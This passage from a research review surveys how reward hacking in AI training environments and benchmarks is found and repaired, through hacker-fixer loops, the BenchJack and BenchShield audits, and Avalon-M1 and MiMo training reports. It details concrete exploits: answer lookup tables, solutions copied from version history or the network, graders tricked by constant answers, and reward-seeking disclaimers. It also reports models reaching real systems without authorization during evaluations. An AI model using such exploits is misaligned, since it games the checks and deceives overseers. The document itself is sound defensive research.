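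The repeated version also cost about six times as much ($1.45 per task compared with $0.24) and gave the fixer many more chances to improve the verifier. The researchers acknowledge that they therefore can't attribute the whole difference to searching again after each repair. A fairer comparison would let the one-off fixer revise its work too, until both methods had cost the same.

In the final results, with three blind attempts per task, GPT-5.6-Sol could still cheat on 13 of the 102 repaired tasks, Opus 5 on 18 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 13. The overlap between these sets is missing, so the number of tasks on which at least one model cheated could be anywhere from 18, if Opus 5 succeeded on every task where the others did, to 44, if the sets are completely separate. A fair comparison of Opus 5 alone with all three models would also have to give Opus 5 nine attempts per task, to match their combined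 total.

### Repairs that reject honest work

A verifier that rejected every submission would stop every cheat, but it would also reject every correct solution. Repairs can push a verifier in this direction without anyone noticing, because a hacker agent's failures look the same whether the verifier has become better or only stricter.

To save time, Zhong and colleagues used a fixed reference solution in place of a solver agent in their KernelBench experiment. That solution never used a standard method of loading custom code, so the fixer could block the method without failing the check. After five rounds, the verifier rejected all 49 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's blind cheats, but it also rejected all of the model's honest solutions. When the researchers relaxed the two faulty restrictions, 98 percent of the honest solutions passed, but so did 61 percent of the cheats.

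The verifiers from later rounds did not have this problem. With the same restrictions relaxed, they still blocked every blind cheat and accepted 98 percent of Gemini's honest solutions and 92 percent of Opus's. The results in the KernelBench table above come from these later rounds or from loops that left honest solutions largely unaffected.

On Terminal-Bench, Zhong and colleagues did use a solver agent, but the share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts that passed still fell from 76.1 to 65.2 percent after the fixer repaired the verifiers. In one task, agents had to debug a program that fits a statistical model, and some cheated by faking the signal that the fit had finished. The fixer added a check that compared the program's calculations with a reference. The check blocked this cheat but also rejected honest programs that used a slightly different form of the model.

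The follow-up adds more safeguards. A reviewer checks that each repair preserves the meaning of the task, the system replays known honest solutions, and a solver that has seen neither the reference solution nor the verifier attempts the task from scratch. This fresh attempt can catch errors that the replay misses. In one task, all 11 replayed solutions passed after a new repair, but a fresh solution failed because the verifier no longer received a file it needed.

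Over the whole process, the honest success rate of Opus 5 fell by about two percentage points with all three safeguards and by 22 points, to 71 percent, without them. Agents that could read the source cheated successfully less often against the version without safeguards (57.5 percent compared with 63.1 percent), so a tester who measured only cheating would have chosen the worse verifier.

The safeguards worked less well on SETA, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest success rate fell from 92.5 to 84.5 percent. Any claim that a wider search makes an environment safer should therefore include the honest success rate, especially if the wider search leads to more repairs.

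### Searching for flaws in whole benchmarks

A hacker agent that attacks one task at a time can miss a flaw in the infrastructure that all the tasks share, or rediscover it hundreds of times. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to audit an entire benchmark. The coding agent first maps how the benchmark runs and scores submissions. It then looks for eight classes of flaw, such as poor isolation, accessible answers and scoring that relies on output the tested agent can alter. Finally, it builds a working exploit and tries to extend it to as many tasks as possible.

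BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws in ten popular benchmarks. Its exploits earned nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. Counting flaws comes closer to counting exploits than counting hackable tasks does, but the totals can differ because some flaws are harmless unless they occur together, and BenchJack built only one exploit for each benchmark.

The results also show that the number of tasks that appear hackable depends strongly on what information the searcher has. BenchJack, which could read the scoring code and looked for a general exploit, could cheat on nearly all 89 tasks in its version of Terminal-Bench. The first audit by Zhong and colleagues, whose agents had to infer the scoring from the task, found cheats on 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Benchmarks also change, and according to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, version 2.1 revised 28 of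 the 89 tasks after community review.

Wang and colleagues patched the benchmarks and ran BenchJack again. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones, as the searchers in the smaller loops had. The patches cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks, which had better separation between the agent and the scoring. After three rounds of patching and searching, the hackable share on those four fell below 10 percent, and it reached zero on two of them. Wang and colleagues did not run a different agent to look for remaining exploits.

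*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) separates the benefit of repeating an audit from the benefit of changing how it works. The researchers ran BenchJack and their own tool, also called BenchShield, five times each on the same tasks, using Claude Opus 5 for both. Their tool traces how anything an agent controls could reach the final score. They checked each tool's reports against exploits that people had identified in real agents' attempts. The table gives the share of known steps in those exploits for which each tool named the route the agent actually used.

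| Benchmark | BenchJack, average run | BenchJack, five runs combined | BenchShield, average run | BenchShield, five runs combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SkillsBench | 21% | 27% | 61% | 67% |
| ClawsBench | 28% | 56% | 69% | 78% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 14% | 16% | 29% | 43% |

On every benchmark, an average run of BenchShield did better than five runs of BenchJack combined. On Terminal-Bench 3, four extra runs of BenchJack added only two percentage points. Its reports there were very consistent only because it kept finding the same narrow set of flaws, much as the ice hockey learner kept finding the same two shots. Both tools used the same model, so changing the search method can matter a great deal.

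The size of the difference warrants caution. The researchers designed BenchShield and also chose the categories used to compare it with BenchJack. They turned off BenchJack's final stage, which builds and tests an exploit. The 12 ClawsBench tasks are variants of one environment, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

More importantly, the comparison supports replacing BenchJack with BenchShield, but not necessarily using both. Zheng and colleagues report what five runs of each tool found, but not what one tool found that the other missed. As with the optimizers in the earlier worked example, the whole benefit may come from one method being better rather than from combining the two.

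### Whether models of one generation share their habits

Zhong and colleagues suggest that a hacker agent's blind spots are less of a concern if it belongs to the same generation as the agent in training. The two agents learned from similar data and have similar abilities, so they should find similar exploits, and the hacker is unlikely to miss one that the other agent would find.

The KernelBench results support only a narrower version of this claim. Blind attacks by one Gemini model led to repairs that worked well against another Gemini model but did not reduce Opus 4.7's success. Whether repairs work against another model may depend more on a shared model family than on a shared generation, but even this is tentative because the results come from one task and a short search.

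In the follow-up, the hacker's model family seems to have less effect on which attackers the repairs stop when the hacker can read the source and target the verifier's actual weaknesses. On Terminal-Bench, Luna's repairs reduced blind cheating by about 60 percent for each of the three outside attackers, compared with the rate once the verifier had its own container. The repairs worked no better against Sol, which comes from OpenAI like Luna, than against Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. On SETA, the reductions were 57 percent for Sol, 56 percent for Gemini and 44 percent for Opus 5.

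If models share habits, a second model would probably overlook many of the same exploits as the first. Exploits devised by people give some idea of what the models overlook. Zhong and colleagues collected eight ways, all proposed by human researchers, of hijacking the software that Terminal-Bench's tests depend on. No agent was known to have used them outside an experiment. When Zhong's team described these exploits to Gemini 3.1 Pro, half of its attacks succeeded on the original verifiers. After the full loop, with source access and sharing, 39 percent still succeeded.

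The blind version of the loop with sharing did no better than leaving the verifiers alone. With honest solutions excluded, the success rate of the human-devised attacks rose from 43 to 51 percent. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the blind hacker never tried this kind of attack, so its fixer left the weakness open while adding more machinery that an attacker could hijack. They also found that source access helped the hacker find exploits on KernelBench that were missing from the public reports they had collected. People and hacker agents each found exploits that the other had missed. This supports combining the two more than it supports adding a second, similar model.

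## Exploits that surfaced only during training runs

After an audit, developers usually train a model in the repaired environment, where it searches for reward for much longer than the auditors did. Developers' reports on these runs show some of the exploits that the earlier searches missed, though the size of those searches is usually unknown.

### Flaws found while Avalon-M1 was training

Zarov and colleagues trained one language model to act as a team of up to nine agents, which shared a sandbox (a closed-off computer system) and had administrator rights in it. Every one to three days, the researchers audited 10,000 to 100,000 recent attempts. They searched the logs for signs of cheating, such as commands that read the verifier's files, and looked for large clusters of attempts with identical scores. They also checked what the three best attempts in each environment had produced.

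Their 305 fixes dealt with these kinds of exploit, among other problems. Some environments had more than one kind.

| Flaw | Environments with a fix |
|---|---:|
| Feedback or error messages revealed answers or hidden tests | 60 |
| A constant answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| A program that agents had to write from scratch could hand the work to an existing tool | 15 |
| Agents could recover the solution from files, version history or the network, or alter what the grader relied on | 14 |
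| The reward rule paid for the wrong thing, such as making more tool calls | 11 |
| A program could store the answers to the public tests | 2 |

Among the other problems, 49 environments had faults that cut attempts short, and 34 had broken tasks or graded answers wrongly.

The researchers had also audited the environments before launch, but their appendix on reward hacking covers those audits in one sentence. Readers can only infer what the audits missed from the flaws that agents found later, though changes made during the run may have introduced some of those flaws.

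### Why the earlier checks missed them

In some cases the designers had foreseen the exploit, but their defence didn't work. One environment required a Redis server, a kind of database, written in Rust. An agent submitted a Rust program that started a server written in Python. The grader was supposed to run submissions in a restricted sandbox that would have prevented this, but the sandbox failed to start on the team's platform and the grader silently ran the program without it. Someone reading the grader's code would have seen the sandbox but wouldn't have known that it never started.

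In another environment, agents had to write a C compiler, which was tested on programs they could see. To catch agents that stored the right outputs in a table, the environment also tested submissions on altered copies of the programs, but the alterations only changed names and spacing. One agent used an existing compiler to produce the outputs, stored them in a table, and looked them up in a way that ignored names and spacing. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best legitimate compiler scored 289. Deeper alterations made the table fail on 98.6 percent of programs.

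Auditors could have found other flaws with very little effort. In one environment, the task was to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a code format used on the web. A program that printed "error" for every test earned 75 percent of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 attempts ended at exactly that score. Zarov and colleagues now recommend checking that trivial policies, such as always failing or doing nothing, score about zero.

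Random guessing needs a similar check. One environment multiplied the share of valid inputs that a program accepted by the share of invalid inputs that it rejected. A constant answer earns 1 × 0 = 0 under this rule, but a coin flip earns 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter of the credit. A measure called Youden's J gives zero in both cases:

J = share of valid inputs accepted + share of invalid inputs rejected − 1.

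Even trivial policies, about the weakest optimizers a tester could add to a search, would probably have exposed many of the 16 environments that rewarded constant answers.

Many of the leaks were also familiar. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a model that copied solutions from version history, build folders and duplicate source directories during early training and evaluation. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that agents used version history to find the correct fix. A tester with a list of these routes could check for them before training, so finding these exploits didn't necessarily require a training run. *IQuest-Q1* describes blocking rules based on cheating that its developers had already observed. Such rules should stop repeats but may not stop a new kind of exploit.

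Some exploits depend on the particular model. In a cricket-betting environment, agents won 61.8 percent of their bets, compared with the 57.5 percent that well-calibrated odds implied. Zarov and colleagues suspect the model remembered some of the results from its earlier training. A reviewer can't find this kind of exploit by reading the environment's code, and a hacker agent based on another model might not remember the same matches.

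### Why a model in training is a strong searcher

A model in training makes far more attempts than most audits cover. If an agent finds an exploit once in 1,000 attempts, an audit of 50 attempts has about a 5 percent chance of including it. The largest audit rounds in the Avalon-M1 run covered an average of about 680 attempts per environment, which would give a 49 percent chance. Ten such rounds would raise the chance to 99.9 percent, even if the model never got better at finding the exploit.

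Training also makes an exploit more common once it has earned a reward. *MiMo-V2.6*, a report on two language models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a method in which the model makes 16 attempts at each task. The algorithm compares the reward Rᵢ of each attempt with the group's average R̄:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄.

The difference between an attempt's reward and the group's average, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. If one attempt cheats and earns a reward of 1 while the other 15 fail, the average is 1/16. The cheat has an advantage of 0.94, and each failure has −0.06. If half the attempts had succeeded honestly, a cheat's advantage would be only about 0.5. An exploit should therefore get the strongest reinforcement on tasks the model can't yet do honestly.

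Testing the model before training can't fully replace this process. Deng and colleagues found that the same starting model could start relying on an exploit at very different times under different training recipes. Thaman compared two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks and linked reinforcement learning to substantially more frequent cheating, but compared only cheating rates, not distinct exploits.

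A model in training can also adapt to repairs, as the Avalon-M1 agents did when they turned from version history to the network. In one coding environment, they did this in 24 of 66 attempts. Those attempts scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. The hacker in a hacker-fixer loop also faces repaired environments, but its parameters stay fixed.

Still, a model in training is a single learner that follows the reward. Like the ice hockey agents, it may settle on one exploit and miss others.

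### A dedicated hack agent before training

Xiaomi's developers found exploits that their training runs had not revealed. They first removed build logs, leftover patches, compiled files and later versions of the code from their coding environments, and blocked network access. They then had a hack agent, guided by examples of cheating from early experiments, attack the environments.

The agent checked the known exploits and looked for new ones. It found many that the developers had not seen in training and that their clean-up did not cover. The developers repeatedly made repairs and reran the agent, which exposed more weaknesses, until it could no longer cheat in any of the environments.

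This is some evidence that a dedicated search can add to what training finds. But the early training runs may have been short, and the hack agent had the advantage of starting from their results. Other searchers might also have found exploits after the hack agent failed.

In the final training run, confirmed cheating stayed below 2 percent of attempts. With about 25,000 attempts per training step, even 1 percent would be about 250 cheats per step. The low rate can't be attributed to the screening alone, because Xiaomi had also trained the model on examples of correcting its own cheating, and a grader cancelled the reward for cheats it confirmed. The rate excludes cheats that the grader missed.

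Zarov and colleagues found that 519 of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks still had the solution in their version history. Xiaomi may not have screened those tasks with its hack agent, but if it did, the agent missed a simple exploit in about a fifth of them.

Without a comparison run in unscreened environments, nobody can tell how much cheating the hack agent prevented. Testing whether diversity helps would also require several searchers with known budgets and a record of which remaining exploits the model then found in training. Developers' reports can't serve as that record, because developers choose what to publish and may not notice all the cheating.

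### Changing the auditor or the method

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* shows more clearly what one search misses. Its author, Shreshth Rajan, tested 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues. For each task, Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the issue, the tests and part of the correct fix, and the model proposed up to three wrong fixes that might pass the tests.

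Rajan ran the proposals in which the model had expressed high confidence and compared the passing ones to the correct fix. After removing copies of the correct fix, Rajan had another model write scripts that ran the remaining fixes on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as hackable if a passing fix behaved differently from the correct one on any of these inputs.

By this test, 11 of the 49 tasks (22 percent) were hackable. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, reported 14, but three of those tasks had passed only with the correct fix. The lower count may still include some acceptable alternatives, since only four tasks showed different behaviour on an input described in the issue.

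The number of hackable tasks found depended heavily on the attacker model. With the same prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks in three runs, or 35 different tasks in total. Three runs therefore found about 24 percent more than the average single run, while switching from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 5.5 more than doubled the number. These totals support using a stronger model, but they don't show whether Sonnet 4 found any hackable tasks that Sonnet 5.5 missed.

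Rajan's audit of Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific tasks, gives more support for using different methods. A language-model agent had up to an hour to attack each task and earned no reward on any of the 61 it finished. Rajan also used a simple program to corrupt correct outputs, for instance by scaling numbers or shuffling rows. The graders for 5 of 40 tasks accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. The agent had attacked four of those five tasks without success.

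The two searches had different budgets, and Rajan had told the agent not to read the tests or tamper with the grading. The program also started from correct answers, which a model in training wouldn't have. Even so, without using a language model, the program found faults that the agent's attacks did not reveal.

### Exploits the model has already learned

When an exploit surfaces only during a training run, the model may have learned it by the time anyone notices. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a case from February 2026, when Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to an earlier copy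 of the model and changed the environments.

By that spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for reward hacking, broken tasks or other faults. In some cases, automated monitors had already flagged an environment correctly but human reviewers had dismissed the warning as a false alarm, so adding more optimizers to search for exploits would not help much if reviewers ignored the results.

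Models can also learn from flawed rewards through saved attempts. Rajan checked 873 attempts from a public dataset that developers had used to train a coding agent. All had passed their tests, but a reviewing model judged 60 (6.9 percent) to be wrong fixes. One contained a special case for the exact path that the test checked. Repairing the tests now would protect future training but wouldn't change what the existing agent has learned.

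The effects may extend beyond the original environments. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments with known exploits. In simulated tests, the model was willing to take harmful actions to complete its tasks, and it behaved worse than it had before this training. Monitoring of real training runs had identified some of these environments, and quality reviews had identified others. A breakdown of which method found which exploits would help show how well the two complement each other.

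### Containing agents that search for exploits

An agent looking for any route to a reward may look outside its environment, so testers need to contain it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which involved Claude models gaining unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic later found a fourth incident that it had missed in its first review. It also concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased against strong evidence that the systems were real, revising its initial view that they had attacked because they believed they were in a simulation. In August 2026, Anthropic asked outside testers to block internet access by default, check the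 isolation before every evaluation, state which systems are off limits, and monitor runs to stop any agent that breaks the rules. The same precautions make sense for hacker agents and for models in training, since Zarov and colleagues saw agents probe the underlying platform in 25 environments.
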